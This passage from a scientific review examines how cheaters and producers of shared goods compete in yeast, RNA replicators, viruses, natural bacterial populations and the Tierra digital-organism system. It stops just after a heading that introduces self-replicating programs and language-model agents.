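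Lindsay, Holder and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental evolution of yeast shows that public-goods upregulation can evolve*, first made a stronger cheater. They deleted *SUC2* from a strain that could import sucrose and digest it inside the cell, so the cheater could grow without producers, though more slowly than producers grew alone. In 24-hour competitions in shaken liquid, it beat the producer at every starting ratio, from about 1% to 90% producers, and its advantage didn't detectably depend on its frequency. Both invasion tests therefore implied that the producers would disappear.

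The researchers started three mixed cultures with about 10% producers and transferred them ten times, or about 100 generations in total. The producers fell to about 6% and then stopped declining. Producers isolated at the end could compete with the original cheater without declining, and they had more invertase activity than their ancestors.

In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, *P. aeruginosa* had responded to cheaters in the opposite way, by making less of the shared siderophore. To test whether extra invertase could help producers against cheaters, Lindsay and colleagues gave the original producer an additional, highly active copy of *SUC2*. Cheaters that started at 10% of a culture did not increase over about 100 generations when the rest were overproducers, but they did increase when the rest were ordinary producers.

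Lindsay and colleagues found two reasons why releasing more sugar can protect a producer against cheaters. The first is that yeast use sugar less efficiently when it is abundant, which also made MacLean and colleagues' mixtures productive. A producer sits in slightly more concentrated sugar than a cheater does, so it normally uses sugar less efficiently. An overproducer raises the sugar concentration throughout the culture, which makes all the cells less efficient. Because efficiency falls steeply at first and then levels off as sugar increases, the cheater loses more efficiency than the producer, and the gap between them narrows. In very dilute sucrose, where this effect is small, overproducers did no better against cheaters than ordinary producers did.

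The second reason is that overproducers capture more of the sugar they release. The extra sugar around the cell induces it to make more of a glucose transporter. Lindsay and colleagues tested this with strains that had only one transporter gene and so took up sugar poorly. In these strains, making more invertase was a disadvantage.

The first of these advantages helps keep contributors from being outcompeted, but it can reduce how much the whole population grows on its food. Mixed cultures with overproducers ended up with fewer cells than those with ordinary producers because they used the sugar less efficiently.

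Raj and Saini (2024), in *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation*, also found that cooperators improved. They started six cultures with equal numbers of cooperators and cheaters in 0.2% sucrose. After one day, only about 30% of the cells were cooperators. If the cheaters had kept that advantage, cooperators would have fallen below 1% within a week. But after about 200 generations of daily transfers, cooperators made up about 70% of the cells in all six cultures.

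In every culture the evolved cooperators had duplicated DNA that contained genes for sugar transporters, and in three they had also duplicated the region with *SUC2*. Raj and Saini conclude that the cooperators probably kept more of the sugar they digested, though they didn't measure this directly. Some cultures had also gained copies of genes for splitting sucrose inside the cell, which would help cooperators without changing how much digested sugar they kept.

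Still, in the payoff model, even a small increase in the private share could matter. With *a* = 0.15 and a cost of 0.01, raising the private share from 1% to 2% would increase cooperators from 10% to about 24% of the population at equilibrium. With a private share of 4%, cooperators would make up about 55%, even though almost all the sugar would still go to other cells.

Cheaters may not have driven these changes. Raj and Saini also evolved cooperators without cheaters, and after 200 generations these cooperators did about as well against the original cheater as cooperators that had evolved alongside it. Lindsay and colleagues also found extra invertase in producers that had evolved alone. In both cases, the cooperators seem to have adapted to living on sucrose and become harder to exploit as a result.

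Neither study shows the proportions at which the mixture of cooperators and cheaters would finally settle. Raj and Saini's evolved cooperators only matched the original cheaters in a one-day competition, which doesn't fully explain how they reached 70% of the culture. The cheaters did not improve comparably during the evolution experiment, but in a longer one they might evolve too, for example by acquiring better transporters of their own.

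### Cheaters that have to touch a cooperator

In all these experiments, the shared good is sugar, which spreads through the medium. Zorrilla González and Travisano (2026), in *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis*, studied a different yeast in which cheaters benefit only by attaching to cooperators. Both strains came from an earlier evolution experiment, and neither was engineered to cooperate or cheat.

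The cooperators form clusters called snowflakes, which grow more slowly than single cells but sink four to five times as fast. The cheaters are single cells, which sink slowly unless they stick to a snowflake. Each day the researchers let a sample of the culture stand for seven minutes and transferred only the bottom fifteenth of it to fresh medium, so most cells that hadn't sunk were left behind.

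The researchers diluted some cultures just before this step, to 75%, 50% or 25% of their full density. The cells had already finished growing, so dilution mainly changed how often cheaters met snowflakes as they sank. This separates the effect of contact from that of competition for food, which is hard to do when the shared good is dissolved.

Over 15 daily transfers, or about 60 generations, cheaters declined relative to snowflakes at every density, and fastest in the most dilute cultures. In separate measurements, fewer cheaters reached the bottom when the cells were sparse, while snowflakes sank equally well at all densities. Cheaters from the end of the full-density experiment behaved much like those from the start, so new mutations probably didn't explain how long they persisted.

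Zorrilla González and Travisano fitted curves to the decline to project where it would level off. The projected share of cheaters was higher in denser cultures. They present these values as summaries of a short trend, not as observed equilibria. That caution seems necessary because a straight line on a logarithmic scale also fitted the ratio of cheaters to snowflakes well, as expected if cheaters were declining steadily to extinction. All the cultures started with equal volumes of the two strains, so the experiment did not test whether a few cheaters could increase among snowflakes.

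## Experiments with RNA molecules and viruses that share copying machinery

Yeast living on sucrose and bacteria short of iron can often grow a little without help from cooperators, but the RNA molecules in these experiments can't replicate without an enzyme called a replicase, which some of them encode. The replicase is a public good because it also copies molecules that don't encode it, as long as they have the end sequences it recognizes.

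### Why the cheaters are short

In the 1960s Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues copied the genome of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, in test tubes that already contained replicase. The genome no longer had to encode anything, and it lost 83% of its length (Matsumura, Kun and colleagues, 2016, *Transient compartmentalization of RNA replicators prevents extinction due to parasites*). The remaining molecule multiplied 15 times faster than its ancestor (*Protein engineering*). A shorter strand generally takes less time to copy. *Primitive Compartmentalization for the Sustainable Replication of Genetic Molecules* explains that an RNA that has lost its function can easily shrink further, because it no longer needs the sequence that encoded the function.

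Bansho, Furubayashi and colleagues (2016), in *Host–parasite oscillation dynamics and evolution in a compartmentalized RNA replication system*, used an RNA that encodes the main part of its replicase, the enzyme it needs to be copied. This RNA is about 2,000 nucleotides (RNA building blocks) long and is kept in a solution that contains the protein-making machinery of *E. coli* but no living cells. Copying errors sometimes delete the replicase gene and leave a molecule of about 220 nucleotides. The researchers call the long, contributing RNA the host and the short, cheating RNA the parasite.

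They measured how fast the enzyme copies each. A replicase that always has a template available makes 3.1 copies of the parasite per minute but only 0.22 copies of the host. It binds the parasite less tightly, which offsets part of this difference. Leaving out the gradual exhaustion of nucleotides, the equations in their model are

d*H*/d*t* = (*k*_H/*K*_H) *R* *H*

d*P*/d*t* = (*k*_P/*K*_P) *R* *P*.

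Here *H* and *P* are the concentrations of host and parasite, *R* is the concentration of unoccupied replicase, *k* is the maximum copying rate, and *K* is lower when the enzyme binds more tightly. With the measured values, the parasite doubles about five times, a roughly 32-fold increase, while the host doubles once.

The amount of free replicase changes both growth rates by the same factor, so in a well-mixed tube the parasite grows five times as fast as the host, whatever their proportions. But parasites make no replicase and occupy what there is, leaving only about 2% of it free at a parasite concentration of 100 nanomolar. As the hosts disappear, less new enzyme is made and each dilution removes some of the old, so the parasites eventually stop multiplying too. As in the chemostat model, the cheaters are expected to take over, and then both populations die out.

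### Hosts in droplets

Bansho and colleagues tested this by starting with hosts alone. They repeatedly let the hosts replicate for five hours, then moved a fifth of the solution into fresh medium. They did this in an ordinary tube and in an emulsion of water droplets in oil, each droplet about two thousandths of a millimetre across. After each transfer they stirred the emulsion hard enough to make the droplets merge and split, which mixed their contents.

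Parasites appeared within 10 hours in both the tube and the droplets, and soon outnumbered hosts by about a hundred to one. In the tube, host and parasite RNAs then declined until the researchers could no longer detect them, and five more rounds of fresh medium didn't bring them back. In the droplets, both also declined, but they began to increase again after 45 hours. They peaked at 70 hours, fell, and kept cycling.

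The droplets help the host by keeping its enzyme close by. A single molecule in such a small space amounts to a concentration of about 0.4 nanomolar, which is enough for copying to proceed. The droplets also separate some hosts from parasites. When the population was sparse, with parasites at 0.1 nanomolar, each droplet held 0.25 parasites on average, and a host had a 78% chance of being in a droplet with none. That chance would be about 8% at 1 nanomolar and practically zero at 10 nanomolar.

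Hosts therefore do better when the population is sparse and parasites do better when it is dense, which, with regular dilution, are the conditions for cycles in Liu and colleagues' model. The low points for the host came 40 to 55 hours apart, or every 8 to 11 rounds. (Liu and colleagues write that the number of bacterial host cells limits replication in these experiments, but there were no cells in them.)

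### A more selective enzyme

Over 43 rounds, the drops in the host's concentration became less severe. The concentration fell to about 0.001 nanomolar at its first two low points, but the third was about a hundred times higher and the fourth about a thousand times higher. To find out why, Bansho and colleagues mixed a host from the last round with a hundredfold excess of parasites. The evolved host reached almost the same amount as the parasite, whereas the original host hardly replicated in such a mixture.

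The enzyme accounted for most of the difference. When the researchers supplied purified replicase from the evolved host, even the original host replicated in the presence of parasites, and the parasites fell below the detection limit. At low RNA concentrations, the evolved enzyme copied its own host 74 times less efficiently than the original enzyme had copied the original host, but it copied the parasite about 2,100 times less efficiently. By these measurements, the host now grew more than five times as fast as the parasite.

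The host's enzyme still drifts freely within the droplet, but molecules without the right sequence benefit little from it. Parasites with that sequence could still use the enzyme, and such parasites later appeared.

Furubayashi, Ueda and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution*, continued the same experiment to 120 rounds, or 600 hours. In the later rounds they found two new kinds of parasite, about 1,070 and 510 nucleotides long. Both had lost part of the replicase gene but kept part of a site where the enzyme binds. The researchers suggest that the evolved enzyme relied more on this site, so the shortest parasites had become harder to copy because they lacked it. If so, being short helps a parasite only while the enzyme can still recognize it.

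They then mixed equal amounts of hosts and parasites from different rounds and measured how much each parasite multiplied in three hours.

| Host | Parasite | Parasite's growth |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 220 nucleotides, round 13 | About 200-fold |
| Round 99 | 220 nucleotides, round 13 | Negligible |
| Round 99 | 1,070 nucleotides, round 99 | About 20-fold |
| Round 115 | 1,070 nucleotides, round 99 | Less than 2-fold |
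| Round 115 | 510 nucleotides, round 115 | About 20-fold |

Each new host resisted the previous parasite, and each new parasite could use that resistant host's enzyme. But the test doesn't explain how the new parasites spread. The host from round 99 multiplied about a thousandfold alongside the 1,070-nucleotide parasite, far more than the parasite did, so over three hours, at least, this parasite did not meet the criterion for a cheater.

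All these results come from a single run. Furubayashi and colleagues measured parasites with a gel that couldn't detect them below about 30 nanomolar, so it is hard to tell how rare the parasites became between peaks.

### Five kinds of RNA

In *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*, Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi (2022) followed an RNA population for 240 rounds (1,200 hours), by which point it contained three host lineages and two parasite lineages. Until about round 190, the host lineages' shares swung between undetectable and nearly 100%. All five lineages then persisted together for the last 50 rounds or so, although the total concentrations of hosts and parasites still rose and fell.

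Mizuuchi and colleagues let each host RNA make its enzyme, stopped further production, and then measured which RNAs that enzyme copied. Host 2's enzyme copied all five RNAs, which were three hosts and two parasites. Host 1 could use its own enzyme or host 2's, and host 3 relied largely on host 2's. One parasite was a specialist that only host 2's enzyme copied well, while the other was a generalist that all three enzymes copied about equally.

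Sorting the population into contributors and cheaters is difficult here. Host 3 made about twice as much replicase as host 2, yet still depended on host 2 for most of its copying. Some full-length molecules contribute nothing. In an earlier experiment, random mutations had left about 60% of a host population unable to make working replicase, so counting all long molecules as contributors would have greatly overestimated the cooperator fraction.

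When the researchers started again with one purified RNA from each lineage, host 3 soon disappeared, and the other four persisted for at least 22 rounds. In simulations, removing one of the four usually caused others to disappear. Without the generalist parasite, host 1 outcompeted host 2, because only host 2 still had a parasite. Without the specialist, host 2 outcompeted host 1, because host 2 replicated slightly faster and resisted the generalist better. Cheaters can apparently help different contributors coexist by suppressing whichever would otherwise win.

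The laboratory evidence for this is weaker than the evidence from simulations. Removing host 2 eliminated the specialist, as predicted. The other removals failed because the missing RNA soon reappeared, through contamination or new mutations. Two further runs produced a similar variety of coexisting lineages with different mutations, but both started with the population that the main experiment had produced after more than 70 rounds, so they were not independent from the beginning.

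### When droplets are not enough

The same kind of RNA can die out even in droplets. In *Experimental evolution toward extinction in a molecular host-parasite system*, Yukawa and colleagues (2026) ran a second long experiment in a flow reactor, which diluted the droplets more often. The population lost diversity over the 5,000 hours (about 1,600 generations) and frequently went extinct in the later stages.

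Tests on individual RNAs suggested that diversity was lost mainly because the RNAs had less time to replicate between dilutions. Yukawa and colleagues attribute the extinctions to highly competitive parasites and to the spread of hosts that replicated poorly. AZoLifeSciences' *Study Shows Environmental Mixing Drives Primitive RNA to Extinction* (2026) puts more weight on frequent mixing, which slowed host replication and left so few RNAs that harmful mutations could accumulate by chance. The reactor changed both dilution and mixing, so comparing it with the earlier experiment can't separate their effects.

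Matsumura and colleagues separated the effect of compartments from the effect of selecting among them. Their long RNA was a ribozyme, an RNA that acts as an enzyme. It cut another RNA, making that RNA fluoresce, but did no copying; the researchers supplied the replicase. They replicated the ribozyme in bulk, in about a million droplets whose contents they pooled after each round, and in droplets of which they pooled only those bright enough to indicate an active ribozyme.

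In bulk, shorter RNAs had replaced the ribozyme by round 4. In unselected droplets, the ribozyme lasted a little longer but had essentially disappeared by round 7. With selection, more than 86% of the droplets with replicated RNA still contained active ribozymes in round 9.

In the first two treatments, the short RNAs were competitors that replicated faster than the ribozyme and didn't need it. Total RNA didn't collapse when they took over, because the replicase came from outside. They became free-riders only when the researchers discarded dim droplets, since a short RNA then needed a ribozyme in the same droplet to reach the next round. Bansho and colleagues' system required no sorting because a droplet without a host made no replicase, so its parasites couldn't multiply.

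The ribozyme's share depends strongly on how many molecules start in each droplet. If the average is λ and the molecules enter at random, a given molecule is alone with probability e^(−λ), which is 55% for an average of 0.6 and 0.1% for an average of 6.9. When Matsumura and colleagues ran round 9 at both densities, the ribozyme's share was 83% at the lower density and 28% at the higher.

They also started a population at 19% ribozymes, mixed with a parasite that replicated 1.46 times as fast. With 0.6 molecules per droplet, the ribozyme's share rose to 92% by round 3 and levelled off. Populations that began with only ribozymes had acquired parasites and kept them. The ribozyme's share thus approached similar values from above and below, as expected of a stable equilibrium, although the values were not exactly the same and the selection was artificial.

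Selection also changed which parasites persisted. In the researchers' model, the most common parasite in bulk replicated 1.60 times as fast as the ribozyme, while the most common one in selected droplets replicated only 1.18 times as fast. A very fast parasite leaves too few ribozymes to make the droplet glow, so the droplet is discarded along with the parasite.

*Selection dynamics in transient compartmentalization* (Blokhuis, Lacoste and colleagues, 2018) identifies compartment size and the parasites' relative growth as the two quantities that matter most. In the model of *Survival of Self-Replicating Molecules under Transient Compartmentalization with Natural Selection*, an RNA that copies both itself and its parasites can persist without artificial sorting under a wide range of conditions, but it remains common only if compartments start with about one molecule each.

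### Defective viruses

Viruses produce a similar cheater, called a defective interfering particle. It has the outer coat of a virus, but its genome lacks genes needed for replication. It can reproduce only in a cell that also contains a complete virus, because it uses that virus's replicase and coat proteins. It is called interfering because an infected cell that contains it releases fewer complete viruses.

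A defective particle's success depends on the number of complete viruses per cell. If there are five on average and they infect at random, 99% of cells contain at least one. If there is one for every ten cells, fewer than 10% do, and most defective particles enter cells where they can't replicate. Defective particles therefore multiply when complete viruses are common, and suppress them. Once complete viruses become rare, the defective particles decline, and the complete viruses recover by infecting cells that contain no defective particles.

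This rise and fall is called the von Magnus effect, after Preben von Magnus, who studied it in influenza virus. Liu and colleagues explain it, like other cycles they discuss, by dilution and density dependence. They also mention models that treat defective particles as predators and complete viruses as prey, because a defective particle can almost eliminate the complete virus's reproduction in a cell they share. The predator-prey explanation seems better for one of their own examples, in which defective particles built up periodically in a continuous culture of influenza virus. Such a culture has a steady supply of fresh cells and no regular bottlenecks, which predators and prey don't need in order to cycle. Liu and colleagues also cite virus experiments in which no cycles appeared.

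### Measured payoffs in a phage

Viruses that can still reproduce alone can also cheat. In a study reported in 1999, Paul Turner and Lin Chao let φ6, a phage (a virus that infects bacteria), evolve under two conditions. In one treatment there were many viruses per bacterium, so several usually shared a cell. In the other there were few, so most had a cell to themselves. Viruses from the crowded treatment outcompeted their ancestor in shared cells. Turner and Chao interpreted this as the evolved viruses taking a larger part of the products that viruses in the same cell share.

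They estimated each type's fitness among its own kind and when rare among the other type, with the ancestor's fitness among its own kind set to 1.

| | Among ancestors | Among evolved viruses |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 1 | 0.65 |
| Evolved virus | 1.99 | 0.83 |

The evolved virus does better in both columns, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Its advantage shrinks as it spreads, from 1.99 times the ancestor's fitness to 1.28 times, but never disappears. A population of only evolved viruses has a fitness of 0.83, 17% below the ancestor's. The population doesn't collapse, because the evolved virus can still make everything it needs.

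In a 2003 follow-up, Turner and Chao grew the ancestor under strictly clonal conditions. Unrelated viruses never shared a cell, so a virus could benefit only from what it and its own copies made. When they competed the resulting cooperators against the cheaters, the payoffs had changed to those of a snowdrift game, so they predicted that the two would coexist.

The cooperators had escaped the prisoner's dilemma after evolving without cheaters, much as yeast cooperators became harder to exploit by adapting to sucrose alone. But coexistence was predicted from measured payoffs, and evolution had already changed those payoffs once.

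### Cheaters as a treatment

Some researchers are engineering defective viral genomes, called therapeutic interfering particles, to persist as cheaters and suppress infections for a long time after a single dose. Liu and colleagues note that the treatment would be less useful if the cheaters could die out during cycles.

In 2024 Pitchai and colleagues tested a particle of this kind in macaques with an HIV-like virus. One injection lowered the amount of virus in the blood more than a thousandfold, and the particles were still detectable more than six months later. A cheater can evidently remain in an animal for months while suppressing the virus it depends on. But HIV and particles derived from it insert their genes into the cell's DNA, so some of the particles may have lasted in long-lived cells without being copied again.

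## Cheaters in natural populations

Researchers who sample a natural population don't know in advance which members are cheaters or what share they started with, as they usually do in laboratory experiments. They can count the members that don't make the shared good, but to tell whether a non-producer is a cheater, they have to find out whether it can still use the good and whether it grows worse without producers.

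### Marine bacteria

Cordero, Ventouras and colleagues (2012), in *Public good dynamics drive evolution of iron acquisition strategies*, sequenced the genomes of marine *Vibrio* and related marine bacteria and tested which strains made siderophores. Even among close relatives with similar ways of life, only some did. Butaitė, Baumgartner and colleagues (2017), in *Siderophore cheating and cheating resistance shape competition for iron in soil*, put the overall split at 40% producers and 60% non-producers.

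The non-producers had lost the genes for making siderophores but kept those for taking them up. They grew poorly when iron was scarce, and adding siderophores improved their growth, so they still needed iron and could get it with siderophores made by others. But as Butaitė and colleagues point out, the study didn't include one-to-one competitions, so it doesn't show that non-producers outgrow producers in a mixture.

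Non-producers were associated with larger particles in the water. In *Microbial Munificence* (2012), Cordero describes these particles as more densely populated, with a higher proportion of cheaters. This fits the idea that cheaters do better near producers.

Searching for uptake genes can miss bacteria that benefit from siderophores. SAR11, the most abundant group of marine bacteria that live on organic matter, makes no siderophores and has no known transporters for them. McRose, Völker and Morel (2026), in *Contrasting Bioavailability of Enterobactin- and Ferrichrome-bound Iron to SAR11*, found that iron-starved SAR11 grew well with enterobactin, a siderophore made by *E. coli* and its relatives, but didn't grow with ferrichrome, which fungi make. Enterobactin releases its iron quickly in seawater, and that is enough iron for a small cell that grows slowly.

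The experiment doesn't show that SAR11 is a cheater, because it used purchased siderophores and had no producers to exploit. But the result fits the Black Queen Hypothesis (Morris, Lenski and Zinser, 2012), which proposes that when some microbes leak a useful product, selection can favour others that lose the genes for making it.

### Soil and ponds

Butaitė and colleagues collected bacteria from eight soil and eight pond communities on a university campus in Zurich. They picked 20 colonies from each and confirmed that 315 of the 320 were *Pseudomonas*. They grew each isolate in iron-poor medium and counted it as a non-producer if it made less than 5% as much pyoverdine as laboratory reference strains. About 28 isolates (8.9%) were non-producers, and they came from 14 of the 16 communities.

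The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, because production varied continuously from none to very high levels. Isolates that made less pyoverdine generally grew less in iron-poor medium, and all grew well when the researchers added iron.

The researchers then chose eight non-producers and paired each with two producers from its own community. In earlier tests, fluid from one producer's culture had helped the non-producer grow, while fluid from the other hadn't. Purified pyoverdine from the helpful producers improved the growth of all eight. Pyoverdine from the other producers helped none of them and slowed the growth of seven, probably because it bound the iron in a form they couldn't take up.

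All the non-producers grew worse than the producers when each strain was grown alone. In mixtures, they beat four of the eight producers whose pyoverdine they could use and lost to the other four. They lost heavily to all eight producers whose pyoverdine they couldn't use.

The four wins are good evidence of exploitation, since these strains did worse alone but better in the mixture. The competitions also show that a strain able to use its neighbour's siderophore doesn't always outgrow that neighbour. All the competitions took place in laboratory medium, so we can only infer that the same strains exploit each other in soil or pond water.

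### Compost with copper

In *Parallel ecological and evolutionary responses to selection in a natural bacterial community*, Hesse, Luján and colleagues (2024) sterilized compost in dishes and added a natural compost community, a laboratory strain of *P. fluorescens*, or both. They then added copper to half the dishes. Siderophores can also bind toxic copper and keep it out of cells, so they may protect neighbours that don't make any.

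After six weeks, the compost bacteria made more siderophore on average in dishes with copper than in dishes without it, while *P. fluorescens* made less, so both moved towards intermediate levels. The share of cheaters can't be calculated from an average, because a population in which everyone makes half the full amount has the same average as an even mix of full producers and non-producers. But copper selected against both very low and very high production, which looks more like a shift to partial contribution than a split into contributors and cheaters.

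Hesse and colleagues also mixed normal *P. fluorescens* with a mutant that made no pyoverdine, starting the mutant at either 1% or 99%. The selection coefficient in the table measures the mutant's advantage after seven days, where 0 means the two strains were equally fit.

| Compost | Mutant starts at 1% | Mutant starts at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Without copper | 0.33 | 0.045 (not clearly different from 0) |
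| With copper | 1.31 | 0.30 |

With copper, the mutant's advantage shrank as it became common but didn't disappear, so the mutant would probably take over if nothing else changed. Without copper, the measured advantage of common mutants is too close to zero to tell whether they would take over or coexist with contributors.

Some of this advantage may come directly from not making pyoverdine, rather than from exploiting producers. When Hesse and colleagues started each strain alone at a high density, the mutant grew about a third faster than the producer. The mutant didn't need pyoverdine under those conditions and gained by not making it. They conclude that both this direct benefit and exploitation could have favoured lower production.

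### Wild yeast

Yeast strains differ in how many genes they have for the sucrose-digesting enzyme invertase. Some domesticated strains have several, and some have no working copy. Greig and Travisano (2004) proposed that conflict between cooperators and cheaters explained this variation. Bozdag and Greig (2014), in *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast*, tested that proposal against the simpler explanation that each strain has adapted to the amount of sucrose where it lives.

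If cheating explains the variation, producers and non-producers should live in the same habitat. If sucrose explains it, strains should be alike within a habitat and differ between habitats with different amounts of sucrose. An earlier survey of 91 strains found 11 non-producers, but most of the strains surveyed were associated with humans. Five of the non-producers came from olive processing and two from human faeces, where sucrose is scarce, though two came from wine, where many producers also live.

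Bozdag and Greig therefore concentrated on *Saccharomyces paradoxus*, a wild relative of baker's yeast that people don't use for fermentation. They tested 65 strains from oak trees and 15 from maples, along with 30 strains of baker's yeast from apparently natural places. All 110 made more invertase than the strain that serves as the cooperator in laboratory experiments.

If non-producers were as common in wild yeast as in Butaitė and colleagues' *Pseudomonas*, a sample of 110 should have contained about ten. At the 91% frequency of cheaters in Sanchez and Gore's flasks, it should have contained about a hundred. The sample can't exclude rare cheaters, because if they made up 1% of wild yeast, a random sample of 110 would miss them about a third of the time.

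Only three strains had extra invertase genes, and all three came from palm nectar, which is rich in sucrose. That fits the sucrose explanation, but the three were close relatives and may have inherited the extra genes from one ancestor. Bozdag and Greig favour the sucrose explanation but acknowledge that their sample varied too little to settle the matter. Strains also differed in how much invertase they made, so the survey doesn't rule out cheaters that contribute a little.

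The laboratory experiments still show how such cheaters would behave if they arose in a dense, well-mixed population, though wild yeast may rarely live in one. Bozdag and Greig suggest that domestication could have made cheating possible by increasing population density or making the environment more stable.

### What a single survey can show

If a single survey finds both producers and non-producers, the mixture may be stable, or the cheaters may be taking over. A cheater that grows 1% faster per generation takes about 270 generations to go from 9% to 60% of a population, and a survey at any point in that time would find both types.

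Cheaters may also keep arising by mutation and dying out. In both *Vibrio* and *Pseudomonas*, non-producers are scattered across the family tree, which suggests that they arise often but doesn't show that they last. Even a gram of soil may contain many separate patches, some with only producers and others with only non-producers, which would look like a single population when mixed in one sample.

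Small samples add uncertainty. If 2 of 20 colonies are non-producers, their true share could plausibly be from about 1% to 32%. Butaitė and colleagues found no non-producers in two communities, but if the true share were 8.9% in every community, two or three of the 16 samples would contain none by chance. The true shares may therefore have been similar across communities or quite different.

To show that the cheaters' share of a population is an equilibrium, researchers would have to sample the same population repeatedly and find that the share stays steady or, better, recovers after a disturbance. Repeated sampling can also reveal the order in which bacteria lose traits, which helps distinguish cheating from the loss of a trait they no longer need.

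### Decades of infection

Cystic fibrosis is an inherited disease in which the airways don't clear properly, and *P. aeruginosa* can infect a patient's lungs for decades. Andersen, Marvig and colleagues (2015), in *Long-term social dynamics drive loss of function in pathogenic bacteria*, studied samples that a Danish clinic had collected over many years, often from the same patient. The samples included over 500 cultures and covered some 240 years of infection, according to Popular Science's *The Microbial Economics of Cheating in Cystic Fibrosis*. The researchers tested whether the bacteria made pyoverdine and its receptor, and looked for mutations affecting either.

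Many populations stopped making pyoverdine. In these populations, some cells first lost the ability to make it but kept the receptor, and cells lost the receptor only after the producers had disappeared. The receptor is useful to a non-producer only while nearby cells make pyoverdine. A lack of need for pyoverdine in the lung would not explain why cells kept the receptor until the last producer was gone.

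The loss of the receptor depended on whether producers were still present, which is stronger evidence than the order in which production and uptake were lost. Making pyoverdine takes many more genes than taking it up, so random mutations would often stop production first. Dingemans, Ye and colleagues (2014), in *The deletion of TonB-dependent receptor genes is part of the genome reduction*, instead attribute receptor losses to a general shrinking of the genome as the bacteria adapt to the lung. That may explain how cells lost the receptor gene, but it doesn't explain the timing.

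A follow-up study found that bacteria without pyoverdine switched to getting iron from haem, the part of haemoglobin that contains it, by increasing their use of an uptake system called *phu* (Andersen, Ghoul and colleagues, *Privatisation rescues function following loss of cooperation*). A cell takes in haem directly through a receptor and releases nothing that a neighbour could use.

Cheating seems the better explanation for most of these losses of pyoverdine production, even though nobody watched the strains compete inside a patient. *Microbial Primer*, a review of bacterial cooperation, treats the switch to haem as proof that the bacteria still needed to scavenge iron. The switch alone doesn't rule out that haem had become a better source. *Building the microbiome in health and disease* objects to social explanations in general on similar grounds, because products that help bacteria colonize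 the lung may stop being useful once the lung has changed. But if haem had simply become the better source, bacteria should have switched to it while they still made pyoverdine, and *Microbial Primer* places the switch after the loss of production.

The outcome also varied between lineages. The researchers followed 12 lineages of one strain for more than 30 years and found five independent losses of pyoverdine production, while three lineages kept it throughout. Pooling one sample from each lineage might have given a mixture of producers and non-producers that looked like coexistence. *Privatisation rescues function following loss of cooperation* suggests that thick mucus may have protected some producers by keeping pyoverdine near the cells that made it.

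The same study found that making more of the shared good can favor cheaters. In 35 young patients, pyoverdine production rose in 36% of lineages within the first two years of infection, and non-producers appeared more often where production had risen. In Lindsay and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, yeast that made extra invertase resisted cheaters better. They also captured more of the extra sugar, which may explain the difference.

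In these lungs, cheaters often reached fixation without destroying the population, because the bacteria had another way to get iron. But producers probably couldn't return, since a rare producer would share its pyoverdine with any neighbour that still had the receptor.

### Goods that cheaters can't use

Most of the laboratory competitions paired a producer with a mutant of the same strain, so the mutant's receptor already fitted the producer's siderophore. The competitions also usually ended before producers could evolve a different siderophore. Producers in nature have had time to do so, and the 16 whose genomes Butaitė and colleagues sequenced made 11 different types of pyoverdine.

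A new type of pyoverdine helps its producer only if the producer's receptor fits it. If both change together, cheaters with the old receptor can no longer get the iron it binds, and the new pyoverdine may take iron away from them. Selection then favours cheaters that gain a matching receptor, through mutation or a gene from another strain. Once cheaters have it, producers benefit from changing again.

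The genomes fit this account. The eight non-producers had between 2 and 10 genes resembling pyoverdine receptor genes, and their receptors were more similar to those of the producers they could exploit than to those of the producers they couldn't. But having many receptors doesn't identify a strain as a cheater, since producers can also use other strains' siderophores. The median was 4.5 such genes in non-producers and 3.5 in producers, and the strain with the most, 19, was a producer.

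How cheaters gain access to what producers secrete may depend on how well the habitat mixes. In soil, fluid from a producer's culture tended to help close relatives more than distant ones, but in ponds relatedness made no clear difference. Butaitė and colleagues suggest that soil cheaters often descend from nearby producers and inherit a matching receptor. In ponds, where strains mix more, cheaters may more often acquire the receptor gene from another strain.

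This kind of coevolution could keep both cheaters and producers in a community even if cheaters would take over from any single type of producer. Butaitė and colleagues describe a laboratory study that put non-producers together with one producer they could exploit and another they couldn't. The non-producers outcompeted the first producer but lost to the second. No strain won overall, and the community's composition stayed stable. Testing the non-producers against only one of the producers would not have revealed this.

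It might also help explain why non-producers were much rarer in *Pseudomonas* than in *Vibrio*. Each *Vibrio* siderophore comes in a single form, so a cheater's receptor for it fits the siderophore from any producer. But the two groups differ in many other ways, and comparing only two groups can't show which difference matters.

Cheaters may also not be the main reason for the variety of siderophores. A producer that binds iron in a form its rivals can't use gains an advantage over other producers too, and Hesse and colleagues think that such competition favoured high production in compost without copper. The variety in the soil and pond samples could have arisen in response to cheaters, but the samples don't show the order of events. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to sample the same community over time and see whether new siderophores spread after cheaters become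 common. Furubayashi and colleagues could follow a similar sequence in their RNA experiment because they had samples from successive rounds.

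## Experiments with self-replicating programs and with language-model agents

A population of programs is easier to follow than bacteria in soil because the computer can save every variant. An experimenter can also switch off mutation to see how a fixed set of variants compete. *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes Tierra, an early system that Ray built around 1990. Its first program was 80 instructions long and only copied itself. The programs shared processor time and a memory of about 60,000 instructions. Whenever the memory was 80% full, the system deleted programs, mostly old ones and those that made many errors. A program couldn't write over another program, but it could run another's code.

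Mutation soon produced a parasite of 45 instructions. A single changed bit had turned a marker in the middle of its parent's code into an end marker, so the parent copied only the first 45 instructions and left out the copying routine. The short program couldn't replicate alone, but it could run the copying routine of a complete program nearby. The original program took about ten processor steps to copy each instruction, so leaving out 35 instructions saved about 350 of the roughly 800 steps needed for a full copy.

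When Ray switched off mutation in Tierra and gave small programs an advantage, hosts and parasites rose and fell in cycles, and neither replaced the other. As hosts became scarce, most parasites had no copying routine within reach. Their failed attempts to copy themselves counted as errors, so the system deleted them sooner and the hosts recovered. RNA hosts in droplets recovered from their parasites for a similar reason. Unlike an RNA parasite, which occupies the replicase that copies it, a Tierra parasite left the host's copying routine available to other programs, so it harmed hosts only by competing for memory and processor time.

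With mutation turned on, hosts evolved resistance, and a new 51-instruction parasite got around it. Later, some hosts gained code that took control of a parasite's processor and made it copy the host instead, which drove the parasites extinct. The survivors evolved into shorter programs that could replicate only next to similar programs. Then 27-instruction cheaters invaded these groups by capturing control as it passed from one neighbour to the next.

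### Programs that steal energy

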